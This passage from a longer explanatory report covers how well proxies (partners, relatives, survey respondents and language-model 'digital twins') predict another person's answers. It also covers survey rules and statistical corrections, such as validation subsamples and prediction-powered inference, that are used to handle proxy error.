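Predictions were off by an average of 1.06 points. People in longer relationships did slightly better, but 30 more years together reduced the error by only about 0.15 points. Age made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the relationship. They suggest the earlier result may reflect that study's small, unrepresentative sample, its unusual dishes, or new couples paying particularly close attention to each other.

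The panel result is the better guide to ordinary food preferences because of its size and sampling, but it doesn't prove that people learn from living together, since badly matched couples may have separated. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no correlation between accuracy and relationship length, and a four-year study of newlyweds that found no improvement. An effect as small as the one in the German panel would be hard to detect in most of those studies, so the findings are compatible and suggest that longer acquaintance helps very little, if at all.

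### Using one's own tastes as a guide

Some of the older couples' errors came from projection, or assuming that someone else shares one's views. When partners' tastes differed, older people guessed that their partner's rating would match their own 48.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% for younger people. Older people's accuracy on those items was 26.1%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When partners' tastes were the same, older and younger people were about equally accurate.

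Projection, or using one's own preferences to predict someone else's, is not always a mistake. In 1986, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale modeled spouses as predicting each other's preferences by starting from their own and adjusting. *Older but not wiser* reports that these predictions, about new product ideas, correlated at only 0.27 with the spouse's actual preferences. The question is whether adjusting makes a prediction more or less accurate than using one's own preference alone.

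In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) argued that when people predict someone's attitudes, they should weigh their own opinion against whatever else they know about that person. He asked people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, their average fellow graduate student or the average married American consumer. Although people already assumed a lot of agreement, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own opinion more weight. Only 24% of those predicting a spouse relied too heavily on their own views, compared with 63% of those predicting consumers.

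An invented example shows how adjusting can do harm. Suppose a wife's own opinions correlate at 0.5 with her husband's, while guesses based on her other ideas about him correlate at 0.2 with his opinions and are unrelated to hers. When two clues are unrelated and on the same scale, the best weights are proportional to their correlations with his opinions, so her own opinions should get 2.5 times the weight of the other guesses.

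- If she uses only her own opinions, her predictions correlate with his at 0.50.
- If she gives both clues equal weight, the correlation is (0.5 + 0.2) / √2, or 0.49.
- If she weights them 5 to 2, it is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.54.

A wife does know things about her husband, but if she gives that knowledge too much weight, her guesses are slightly less accurate than if she had assumed he agreed with her about everything. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports that the married couples in Hoch's study would also have been more accurate if they had assumed their spouses shared all their views.

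The couples who rated dishes, movies and kitchens would have guessed less accurately if they had always chosen their own rating. The table of their results shows that this would have matched only about 34% of their partner's ratings, fewer than they actually got right. Partners gave identical ratings to 34.5% of the items, compared with 30.5% for unrelated men and women of the same age group. People's own tastes were a weak clue because they were hardly more like their partners than like strangers. Projection therefore works well only when two people are alike on the question at hand, and the guesser often doesn't know whether they are.

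### Imagining and asking

In 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that telling participants to imagine another person's point of view did not consistently make them more accurate than participants who weren't told to. Some participants read strangers' emotions from photographs or tried to spot lies, while others predicted the opinions and preferences of partners or people they had just met. In the tests with strangers' faces, postures and statements, the instruction made people slightly less accurate overall. When the researchers described several of the experiments to 336 people, 68% expected that imagining the other person's point of view would make predictions more accurate.

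A final experiment also tested asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all of the statements or half of them.

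| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right | Thought they got right | Confidence, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 | 7.00 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 | 6.65 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 | 7.55 |

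Asking about every statement raised the number of correct predictions by three quarters. Imagining may have made predictions worse. The number of correct predictions fell from 4.90 to 3.95, which could be due to chance, but the average error also grew from 1.46 to 1.71 points, a statistically significant difference. Each group had only about 20 couples, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

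People who had asked about half of the statements improved on that half, but did no better on the rest than people who had asked nothing. This is unsurprising, because the statements came from a set that researchers had designed to be unrelated. Knowing one answer would help more in guessing the answer to a related question, since someone's view of one tax might suggest their view of another.

Participants' confidence ratings and their estimates of how many answers they got right did not differ significantly between the five groups, and neither measure was significantly correlated with accuracy. Someone who guesses may therefore feel as sure as someone who has asked, and see no reason to ask.

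Even predictors who had discussed all 20 statements with their partners got fewer than half exactly right, because the partners had answered in ordinary words and the predictors had to turn those words into numbers. Most guesses were close, with an average error of 0.88 points. An agent would have to do the same conversion if a user said "my knee's pretty bad today" and the clinic's form required a number from 0 to 10.

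### Predicting a patient's treatment choices

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors may ask a surrogate, usually a family member, to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. Relatives therefore have a strong reason to predict correctly. The patient can't confirm the prediction afterwards, so researchers study people who can still decide for themselves. In *Substituted judgment*, researchers asked chronically ill older patients whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation in their current health, and whether they would want it if they had progressive dementia. They then compared the patients' decisions with the views of close relatives and primary care providers.

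*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Meeker and Jezewski reviewed 51 studies of families' decisions at the end of life and described surrogates' accuracy in hypothetical scenarios as low to moderate.

Like any percent agreement, the 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often patients made the same choice as one another. It does show that people often guess wrong even when the relationship is close and the consequences are serious. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and a relative facing a real decision might think harder or be too distressed to think clearly.

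Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than others, and neither did those who had already discussed treatment preferences with the patient. Asking did help a great deal in the couples experiment, perhaps because those couples discussed the exact statements a few minutes before the test. A family conversation about not wanting to "be kept alive on machines" may have happened years earlier and may leave unclear whether the patient would accept a week on a ventilator to recover from pneumonia. This explanation would also fit the result that asking about some statements did not help with the rest.

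### When other people are the better judges

Most of these studies count a prediction as right if it matches the target's own answer, which is reasonable for tastes and opinions but less so for abilities. Vazire and Mehl documented laypeople's strong belief that people are the best experts on themselves. Vazire's 2010 model of "self-other knowledge asymmetry" predicts that people are the best judges of their own inner traits, such as anxiety, but that others may be better judges of traits on which people want to look good, such as intelligence.

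Manis (2022), in *Love isn't blind*, describes a later study in which romantic partners generally judged each other's abilities about as accurately as people judged their own. In the Texas study, if a student overrated his intelligence and his girlfriend predicted a more realistic rating, Swann and Gill would have counted her as wrong. That was fair, because they had asked her to predict his answer rather than his actual intelligence, but she may have known him better than her score suggests.

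Gill and Swann (2004), in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, found that people are fairly accurate about what they need to know to get along in a particular relationship. For example, a woman may predict very well how her husband behaves at home but have little idea how he behaves at work.

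## How survey offices prevent and correct proxy error

Even people who know each other well often guess each other's answers wrong, so survey offices set rules about who may answer for someone else and how. Researchers then try to correct the remaining errors statistically.

### Requiring self-reports for some questions

Canada's National Population Health Survey, which began in 1994/95, restricted proxy answers more for personal questions than for factual ones, as Shields explains in *Proxy reporting in the National Population Health Survey*. In the general part, one knowledgeable person answered mostly factual questions about everyone in the household, such as which illnesses a doctor had diagnosed. In the health part, interviewers asked one randomly chosen member about more personal subjects, including drinking and mental health. They accepted a proxy only if the chosen member was under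 12 or could not answer because of special circumstances, such as a disability. Even then, they left the most subjective questions blank.

Interviewers largely followed the rule. In 1996/97 proxies answered the health part for only 2.6% of people aged 12 or over, but for 17% of those aged 85 or over. The blanks are therefore concentrated among people too ill to be interviewed, so the survey's mental health statistics leave out some of the people most likely to be struggling.

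Shields also tested whether having fewer proxies changed the answers, using two data files that contained the same questions from the general part. One file covered every household member, and proxies answered for 42% of them. The other covered only the randomly chosen members, and proxies answered for 28%. Both files were weighted to represent the same population, which removes much of the selection problem.

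| Condition | File with 42% proxies | File with 28% proxies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one chronic condition | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Allergies other than food | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Back problems | 12.8% | 14.2% |
| Migraine | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Diabetes | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Heart disease | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The file with fewer proxies shows more allergies, back problems and migraine, but no more diabetes or heart disease. Shields suggests that relatives are reminded of serious illnesses, for example by seeing someone take medicine, and can name them correctly. She treats the higher figures as probably more accurate, but acknowledges that some people might have reported a problem such as a sore back without a diagnosis, although the survey asked only about conditions that a health professional had diagnosed.

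Proxies probably don't explain the whole difference between the files. If they did, having a proxy would have to lower a person's chance of a reported chronic condition by about 24 percentage points (the 3.6-point difference between the files divided by 0.147, the difference in the share of proxies). When Shields compared self-respondents with people who had proxies, adjusting for age, self-rated health and other characteristics, self-respondents had 1.6 times the odds of a reported condition, which corresponds to about 12 points. Some of the rest may come from who agreed to the longer interview, since the response rate for the health part was 79%.

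The survey also interviewed some people every two years to measure changes in their health. People who had a proxy in 1994/95 but answered for themselves in 1996/97 had twice the odds of a newly reported chronic condition as people who had a proxy both times. People who answered for themselves both times had 1.4 times the odds. Switching from a proxy to a self-report therefore probably created some false new cases. In 1998/99 Statistics Canada told interviewers to question the people in the two-yearly interviews directly in both parts, although interviewers could still accept a proxy in the general part to avoid losing the answers.

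### Choosing the best-informed proxy

For the general part, the Canadian interviewers' manual suggested that the knowledgeable person should often be the mother, because she knows more about the family's health. Shields found that female proxies had 1.4 times the odds of male proxies of reporting at least one chronic condition, after adjusting for the characteristics of the people they answered for. This is consistent with women knowing more, but nobody checked the reports against medical records.

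According to *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, people who cannot take part in the Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey choose their own proxy, often a spouse or child but not necessarily a relative. In the research on treatment decisions, however, surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their wishes no better than other surrogates did.

Many child health surveys interview only the "most knowledgeable adult" in the household. *Using an alternative to "most knowledgeable adult" as a selection rule* (Eisenhower, Immerwahr and colleagues, 2012) tested a looser rule in a New York City telephone survey of 3,002 households with children under 13. Interviewers accepted any adult who said they knew the child well enough to answer. Near the end of the interview, they asked how much that adult knew about the child compared with the other adults at home.

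In households with several adults, 22% of respondents said they knew more than anyone else. These respondents reported an average of 7.3% of the conditions and developmental problems they were asked about, compared with 4.7% for the other respondents. Both groups left 0.8% of questions unanswered, and their answers were statistically similar on 14 of 16 numerical questions. The looser rule nearly doubled the number of adults who could answer in these households, from 2,499 to 4,833.

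Eisenhower and colleagues call the difference in reported conditions small, but the best-informed adults reported over 50% more conditions. These adults may have noticed more, or their children may have been less healthy, since they were more likely to live in low-income households. The researchers neither randomly assigned the rules nor checked the answers, so the study shows that the looser rule makes interviewing easier but not that answers stay as accurate. They also relied on adults to judge how much they knew, and the research on couples gives reason to doubt such judgments.

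### Recording who answered

The Medicare Health Outcomes Survey, which is sent to older people in managed care plans, includes the question "Who completed this survey form?" In the household survey used for *Assessing the proxy response bias of EQ–5D-3 L in general population*, interviewers recorded whether each person answered for themselves. Researchers need this information to estimate or correct proxy error, though collecting it does not make any answer more accurate.

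One flag per person may not be enough to show who answered the questions. In a Canadian household, a wife might complete the general part for her husband, who then answers the health part himself, so researchers need to know who answered each part. An agent could save the source of every field on a form, including whether it looked up the answer or inferred it.

### Telling proxies whose viewpoint to take

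When a daughter is asked about her mother's pain, she could give her own opinion or the answer she thinks her mother would give. Health researchers call these the proxy–proxy and proxy–patient perspectives. US and European drug regulators define a proxy report as one given from the proxy–patient perspective.

*Proxy reporting in health* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the instructions that researchers had given to family members and other unpaid carers, and found only 12 suitable studies. Eight asked carers to answer from both their own viewpoint and the patient's, and four asked only for the patient's. The wording varied widely. One study told carers to forget themselves and gave detailed guidance on imagining the patient's feelings, while another just asked them to answer as if they were the patient. None of the studies checked whether carers had followed the instructions.

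Evidence is mixed on whether proxies match self-reports better when they take the patient's viewpoint or give their own. At an orthopedic clinic, agreement was "substantial" when proxies took the patient's viewpoint and "moderate" when they gave their own. An earlier review found that taking the patient's viewpoint also narrowed the gap between proxy ratings and self-ratings of quality of life for people with dementia. In a cancer study, however, proxies agreed better with patients about everyday functioning when giving their own view. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues suggest that the instruction to take the patient's viewpoint sometimes fails because imagining someone's point of view provides no new facts about them.

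The instruction is still useful because it tells the proxy whose view to give. If a man who uses a wheelchair does not consider himself disabled, his wife should say "no" when asked how he would answer a question about whether he is disabled, but she could reasonably say "yes" when asked for her own opinion. Without an instruction, researchers would not know whose view she had given.

### Modeling who ends up with a proxy

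After the interviews, researchers can try to correct for selection statistically. Hill (1987), in *Response Errors in Labor Surveys*, tried this with SIPP data on 3,848 working men, mostly aged 25 to 55, who lived with someone who could answer for them. Proxies had answered for slightly more than half. Average reported earnings for December 1983 were almost identical for the men with proxies and the men who answered for themselves, which might suggest that proxies made no difference.

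Hill worried that unrecorded characteristics might affect both a man's pay and his chance of answering for himself. An ambitious man, for example, might earn more and be keener to talk to the interviewer. Hill used a three-step method that the economist James Heckman developed.

1. Estimate each man's chance of answering for himself from recorded facts, such as his working hours, his marital status and how many other adults could answer for him.
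2. Calculate a correction term that shows how surprising the actual outcome was. If a man had a 16% chance of answering for himself and did so, the term is 1.52. If his chance was 84%, it is only 0.29. For men with proxies, the term is negative.
3. Fit an equation in which reported earnings depend on education, work experience, race, whether the man answered for himself, and the correction term.

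In the final equation, the coefficient on answering for oneself estimates the difference in reporting, and the coefficient on the correction term estimates the effect of selection. The calculation assumes that the unrecorded influences on who answers follow a normal distribution. It works best if some facts, such as whether the interviewer called at a weekend, affect who answers without directly affecting pay.

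After the correction, self-reports were $409 a month lower than proxy reports, a gap of more than 20%. The raw averages had hidden this gap because men who earned more than expected for their education, experience and race were more likely to answer for themselves. Hill suggests that some men reported their take-home pay while their proxies divided an annual salary by 12.

However, the estimate is fragile. The correction term and the variable for answering in person had a correlation of 0.96, which makes their effects hard to separate. The main result disappeared when Hill included working hours in the earnings equation. It also lost statistical significance when he allowed education, experience and race to have different effects on self-reported and proxy-reported pay, and the data were not sufficient to determine whether he should allow this.

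Hill also had no pay records to show which group's answers were more accurate. The later comparison with tax records found no substantial proxy bias in married people's earnings. That makes a general gap of 20% doubtful, although the tax study covered a period about 20 years later.

Another of Hill's results fits the idea that proxies answer from a general impression. Proxy reports varied more than self-reports overall, but they varied less than self-reports once he removed men with reported earnings above $8,000 a month. He suggests that proxies may have based their figures on what someone with the man's education, experience and race would typically earn. Such answers would fit his equation well even if they were wrong.

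### Matching people who were equally likely to have a proxy

Ellis, Bannister and colleagues, in *Utilization of the propensity score method*, applied a different method, propensity scoring, to the Medicare Health Outcomes Survey. A propensity score is the estimated chance that someone has a proxy, given their recorded characteristics. If two people have the same score but only one has a proxy, comparing them is a little like an experiment in which chance decided who answered.

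The researchers first compared 65,668 forms completed by proxies with 457,837 completed by the people themselves. They then calculated everyone's propensity score from age, education, illnesses, difficulties with daily activities and other characteristics. They divided the scores into ten bands and drew equal numbers of proxy and self-completed forms from each band, 3,450 of each kind in total. In the table, a health score of 50 is the US average, and higher scores mean better health.

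| Measure | Proxy, before | Self, before | Proxy, after | Self, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health score | 34.0 | 41.0 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Mental health score | 46.7 | 52.6 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Difficulty dressing | 36.4% | 9.9% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| Sad for two weeks or more in the past year | 39.8% | 20.8% | 43.4% | 42.7% |

Matching removed most of the differences, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that it can be quite useful for reducing selection bias. But it may also have hidden some proxy error, because they calculated the scores partly from the answers they wanted to test. Suppose a son wrongly reports that his mother has difficulty dressing. Matching will tend to compare her with self-respondents who do have that difficulty, so his mistake won't appear as a difference between the groups. To avoid this, researchers would need to match on facts from another source, such as medical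 records.

Propensity scores are also reliable only if the recorded characteristics include everything important that affects both the answers and who needs a proxy. The characteristics used here didn't include dementia. In the band with the highest scores, 1,002 people had proxies and only 152 answered for themselves, and those 152 may have been unusually capable for people with so many problems.

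### Correcting comparisons between the sick and the healthy

Proxy errors can also distort research into the causes of disease. A case-control study compares the past habits or exposures of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of people who do not (the controls). If the disease kills quickly, relatives have to answer questions for many of the cases. A 1988 paper by Walker, Velema and Robins is about analyzing case-control data that come partly from proxies.

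In a hypothetical study, half of the cases and 30% of the controls are heavy drinkers. Proxies correctly identify 90% of the heavy drinkers but also report heavy drinking for 20% of everyone else. The odds ratio is the odds of heavy drinking among cases divided by the odds among controls.

| Who answers | Cases reported as heavy drinkers | Controls reported as heavy drinkers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
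| Everyone, accurately | 50% | 30% | 2.33 |
| Proxies for cases, accurate self-reports for controls | 55% | 30% | 2.85 |
| Proxies for both | 55% | 41% | 1.76 |

Using proxies only for the cases exaggerates the link between drinking and the disease, while using them for both groups understates it because the errors make cases and controls look more alike.

If researchers know the proxies' error rates, they can correct the reported shares. The standard method subtracts the rate of false "yes" answers from the reported share, then divides by the difference between the rates of correct and false "yes" answers. For the cases, this gives (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. For the controls, it gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 30%. The odds ratio returns to 2.33.

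The correction assumes that proxies make errors at the same rates for cases and controls. This is hard to check when the cases have died, as in Tomkins's Russian study. A widow who blames alcohol for her husband's death might remember his drinking differently from a woman whose husband is alive. If the rate of false "yes" answers were 30% for the dead men instead of 20%, proxies would report 60% of them as heavy drinkers. A correction based on the living men would then give an odds ratio of 3.11.

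### Collecting both answers from some people

A validation subsample lets researchers measure the difference between proxy answers and self-reports in the population they are studying. Suppose a hypothetical survey has only proxy answers to a yes-or-no question about 1,000 people, and 30% of those answers are "yes". For another 200 people from the same population, it collects both a proxy answer and a self-report.

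| | Proxy says "yes" | Proxy says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says "yes" | 28% | 10% | 38% |
| Person says "no" | 3% | 59% | 62% |
| Total | 31% | 69% | 100% |

In the smaller group, 38% of people say "yes" for themselves and proxies say "yes" for 31%, so the proxy figure is 7 points too low. Adding those 7 points to the figure for the larger group gives

corrected rate = 0.30 + (0.38 − 0.31) = 0.37.

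The correction is worthwhile because it gives a more precise estimate than the 38% from the 200 self-reports alone. Researchers usually measure precision by the standard error, the typical size of the error due to the chance selection of people.

- For the 1,000 proxy answers, the variance of the "yes" share is 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000, or 0.00021.
- For the correction, the two answers differ for 13% of people and the average difference is 0.07. The variance is (0.13 − 0.07²) / 200, or about 0.00063.
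- The two variances add up to about 0.00084. The square root gives a standard error of 0.029.

The 200 self-reports alone have a variance of 0.38 × 0.62 / 200, or 0.00118, and a standard error of 0.034. The survey would need about 282 self-reports to match the precision of the corrected estimate, so the proxy answers have saved about 82 interviews.

The method requires the 200 people to be typical of the whole group in how their answers differ from their proxies'. Choosing them at random is the best way to achieve this, but if busy people refuse to take part, the correction will reflect only those who had time. The method also treats self-reports as correct, although self-respondents in the SIPP record check left out many of their own benefits.

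More basically, the proxy's answer is still researchers' best guess for any one person, and this limit matters for agents. In the smaller group, a proxy's "yes" matches the person's own answer 90% of the time (28 out of 31), and a "no" matches 86% of the time (59 out of 69). Changing a "no" to a "yes" would therefore be right only 14% of the time.

Among the 1,000 people with only proxy answers, about 101 of the 700 recorded as "no" would have said "yes", and about 29 of the 300 recorded as "yes" would have said "no". The researchers can estimate these numbers but don't know which people's answers are wrong. They can therefore correct the average but not the roughly 130 individual errors, which would remain if the answers were used to fill in people's medical forms.

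An average correction can also mislead when researchers compare groups. Suppose the 7-point gap is really 12 points for men and 2 for women, in a sample that is half men and half women. Adding 7 points to both would leave the men's figure 5 points too low and the women's 5 points too high, so the comparison would be off by 10 points. Researchers can calculate a separate correction for each group if they have enough self-reports from each. Correcting a proxy's answer about one particular person would require that person's own answer, which would make the proxy's unnecessary.

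### The same correction for AI-generated answers

In 2023 machine learning researchers introduced prediction-powered inference, a way to combine many cheap AI predictions with a smaller number of human answers. For an average, the formula is

estimate = average AI prediction + average of (human answer − AI prediction).

The first average covers the large group, and the second covers the people with both a prediction and a human answer. If the 1,000 proxy answers in the example came from an AI system, the formula would again give 0.30 + 0.07, or 0.37. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same formula in the 1970s. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection but notes that most of the newer work goes beyond averages to quantities such as the relationship between two variables.

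A later version of the method decides how heavily to rely on the predictions:

estimate = human average + weight × (AI average in the large group − AI average in the small group).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI system. Mozer explains that the weighted formula also matches an older survey method, which sets the weight by how much the human answers change with the predictions. In the example, people say "yes" 90% of the time when the prediction is "yes" and 14% of the time when it is "no", so the weight is the difference, about 0.76. The estimate is still 37%, but the standard error falls from 0.029 to 0.026.

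Mozer also warns that if an AI system makes different errors for the treated and untreated people in an experiment, a single correction for everyone gives a biased estimate of the treatment's effect. Collecting more human answers does not reduce that bias.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much the method helps on 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey and 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. For both surveys, the large group was the more than three million people in a Census Bureau file, which has facts such as their age, education, occupation and income but no answers to the survey questions. The table shows how many extra interviews the predictions were worth, averaged over the questions.

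| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best-performing language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

A 12% gain would be valuable for a national survey because interviews are expensive, but it requires very little skill at predicting individuals. If a model explains a share R² of the variation between people's answers, the survey becomes as precise as one 1 / (1 − R²) times as large. A gain of 12.2% corresponds to an R² of about 0.11, which leaves 89% of the variation unexplained. Even the best results, gains of about 34% to 36% for self-rated health and a few other questions, correspond to an R² of only about 0.26.

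The language models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Qwen3, all from 2025, and newer models may do better. But any model can infer only so much from a demographic profile. The statistical model for the health questions was trained on more than six million earlier records, and its average gain was still only 12.2%. Wei and Zhu think language models are mainly useful for new questions, for which nobody has training data. GPT-5-mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 people's answers.

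Like the validation subsample, prediction-powered inference assumes that the two groups represent the same population. It cannot correct for people who refuse to take part. The gains also vary between questions, so a survey office has to decide which questions most need human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) considers how to divide the available respondents among questions before a survey begins. Other things being equal, a question needs more human answers if the AI system's errors on it vary widely from person to person.

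In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) propose building this kind of correction into a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. Each person would answer only some of the questions in a given round, and a language model would fill in the rest. In later rounds, people would answer questions that the model had previously answered for them, so researchers could check its performance and correct the overall results using prediction-powered inference or a similar method.

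So far, Romberg and colleagues have tested only whether people would join. In June 2026 they surveyed 1,201 people in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 83% said they would likely join an ordinary panel, and 69% said the same of a hybrid one. Those willing to join a hybrid panel viewed AI more positively, were more often men and leaned further right politically. A hybrid panel could therefore have its own selection problem, and a correction based on its members might not suit everyone else.

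The proposal also includes showing people some of the answers the model generated for them and asking whether they are right. Unlike the statistical corrections, this could fix an individual's answer. Romberg and colleagues expect it to take less effort than answering from scratch, but people may accept a plausible answer without thinking about it. The pilot did not test how often they would notice a mistake.

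## AI models tested on predicting one person's answers

Statistical methods can correct errors in an average, but an agent that fills in a form needs the right answer for one user. To test whether language models can supply such answers, researchers are building digital twins, which are language models given data about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

### Building a digital twin

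Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built twins from answers that people in France, Germany and Spain gave in 2021 and 2022 to the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which covers people aged 50 and over. For each person, they wrote out about 175 questions and answers as text, starting with the person's country and age. One line might show that a woman "sometimes" feels full of energy. They left out the question they wanted to test, asked a language model to predict the person's answer, and compared the prediction with the real answer.

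A second, simpler twin of each person used only seven facts: country, age, gender, employment status, income, education and marital status. Both twins represent the same person, so any difference in accuracy comes from the extra answers in the fuller one.

Other researchers use different data. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models eight of a person's earlier survey answers, with or without a profile of up to 15 demographic facts. An agent that works from a user's messages has data like that in the first study, while one that works from old forms has data closer to that in the second.

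Withholding the answer a model is asked to predict doesn't always make the test fair. If the remaining text includes how many cigarettes someone smokes a day, predicting whether they smoke requires no insight. High accuracy may then reflect how much the questions overlap.

### What a score has to beat

Suppose a twin matches 72% of a woman's answers to a questionnaire. That sounds good, but always choosing the most common answer would have matched 68%. Nor could any twin be expected to reach 100%, because when the woman fills in the questionnaire again two weeks later, she repeats only 80% of her own answers. The twin has covered a third of the distance between the typical answer and her own consistency:

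(72 − 68) / (80 − 68) = 0.33.

Researchers sometimes instead report normalized accuracy, the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Here it is 72 / 80, or 0.90. But always choosing the most common answer would score 68 / 80, or 0.85, so a high normalized accuracy alone does not show that a twin predicts anything specific to the individual.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), an influential early study by Park and colleagues, used this measure to test agents built from long interviews with 1,052 people. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the agents reached a normalized accuracy of 0.85 but had no advantage in economic games. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interviews predict a person's answers better than a demographic description does. The 0.85 therefore reflects some knowledge of individuals, but we would need the score from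 always predicting the typical answer to know how much.

Correlations need similar care. The table below shows invented answers from three people on a scale from 1 to 5, along with the answers of a twin that predicts the same typical answers for everyone.

| | "I am polite" | "I enjoy parties" | "I often feel sad" | Correlation with the twin's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
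| Ben | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Twin, for everyone | 5 | 3 | 2 | |

The last column shows profile correlations, which compare answers across questions for one person. They average 0.85 simply because most people call themselves polite and few say they are often sad. An item-level correlation compares answers to one question across people, so it shows whether the twin correctly predicts that Ben enjoys parties more than Carla does. This twin predicts no difference between them because it gives everybody a 3.

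### How well twins predict individuals

Zhang and Ma (2026) report both kinds of correlation in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They tested six language models on 17 tasks, using a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions. Many of the tasks were puzzles from research on how people make decisions.

Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the profile correlations were medium to large. But most item-level correlations were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people. People may answer some of these puzzles inconsistently, which would limit how well any method could predict their answers. Twins might therefore do better on more stable facts and opinions.

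A low average error can hide the same weakness. Suppose eight out of ten people score 3 on a personality trait, one scores 1 and one scores 5. Predicting 3 for everyone gives an average error of only 0.4 points, but the predictions for the two unusual people are each off by 2 points.

To detect this, Di Cursi and colleagues compared each model's predictions with values drawn from the general population's scores, and with the same model's answers when it had no text from the person. They also checked people with low, middling and high scores separately. Giving the models a person's posts did not consistently improve their predictions. The models did better on people who scored near the middle on each trait. For people at the extremes, they often predicted values close to the average, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

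When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores, it turned them into consistent questionnaire answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. Inferring the scores from ordinary posts was harder for GPT-4. The study used older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may infer more.

Demographic facts alone give models little basis for predicting a person's answers. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 people and 16 questions from the World Values Survey. On questions about gender, three models matched the exact answer 30% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and method. The researchers describe overall accuracy as slightly above random. In one case, the model predicted that a man born in the 1970s would strongly disagree that university matters more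 for a boy than for a girl, but he had agreed.

A poll can look right even when many of the individual predictions behind it are wrong. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments by the survey company Verasight. In the first, GPT-4o-mini received the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents. Its estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was off by only about four points, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of him as approving. Mistakes in the other direction must have canceled out many of these errors.

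### Whether more information helps

Garzón and colleagues found that twins given about 175 of a person's earlier answers were more realistic than twins given seven demographic facts. They tested questions about attitudes to financial risk, how far ahead people think, and financial knowledge. The demographic twins' answers clustered too closely around the population average. On questions with a correct answer, these twins were right too often and rarely said "don't know". The twins given earlier answers had the same faults to a lesser degree.

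The extra answers also helped the twins reproduce how one characteristic changes the effect of another. Earlier research had found that retirement savings depend on risk tolerance, thinking about the future and knowledge of retirement planning, and that the effect of each depends on the others. For example, knowing about pensions may do little to raise the savings of someone who never thinks about old age. Garzón and colleagues repeated this study with twins of Americans from the General Social Survey. Both kinds of twin reproduced the separate effects, but only those given the extra answers showed combined effects, some of which had the wrong size or direction.

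Other studies found less benefit from adding data. Wang and colleagues cite *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors* for evidence that twins built from hundreds of answers respond much like twins built from demographics alone. In their second experiment, Morris and colleagues added voters' turnout history, an opinion on tariffs and a newer model, GPT-5. Predictions of how people would vote in the midterms improved the most with the fullest information, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models more of a person's posts did not steadily reduce the error.

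The relevance of the information models receive probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and Ma varied what they told models about a person before the models predicted that person's answers to a personality test. Models did best with all the available information, but nearly as well with a smaller set of answers closely related to personality. They did worse with demographics alone. Similarly, asking a partner about some statements did not help people predict the partner's views on unrelated ones. An agent with ten years of a user's emails may still have no information that helps it answer a particular question on a form.

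Demographics add little once a model has some of a person's relevant answers. When Wang and colleagues added a person's demographic profile to eight earlier answers, the typical model's prediction error fell by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. They measured error with the Brier score, which compares the probability a model gives to each possible answer with the answer the person chose.

### The habits of human proxies

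Human proxies who answer from a general impression of someone tend to give answers that vary too little and are too consistent with one another. Tests have found similar patterns in language models' answers.

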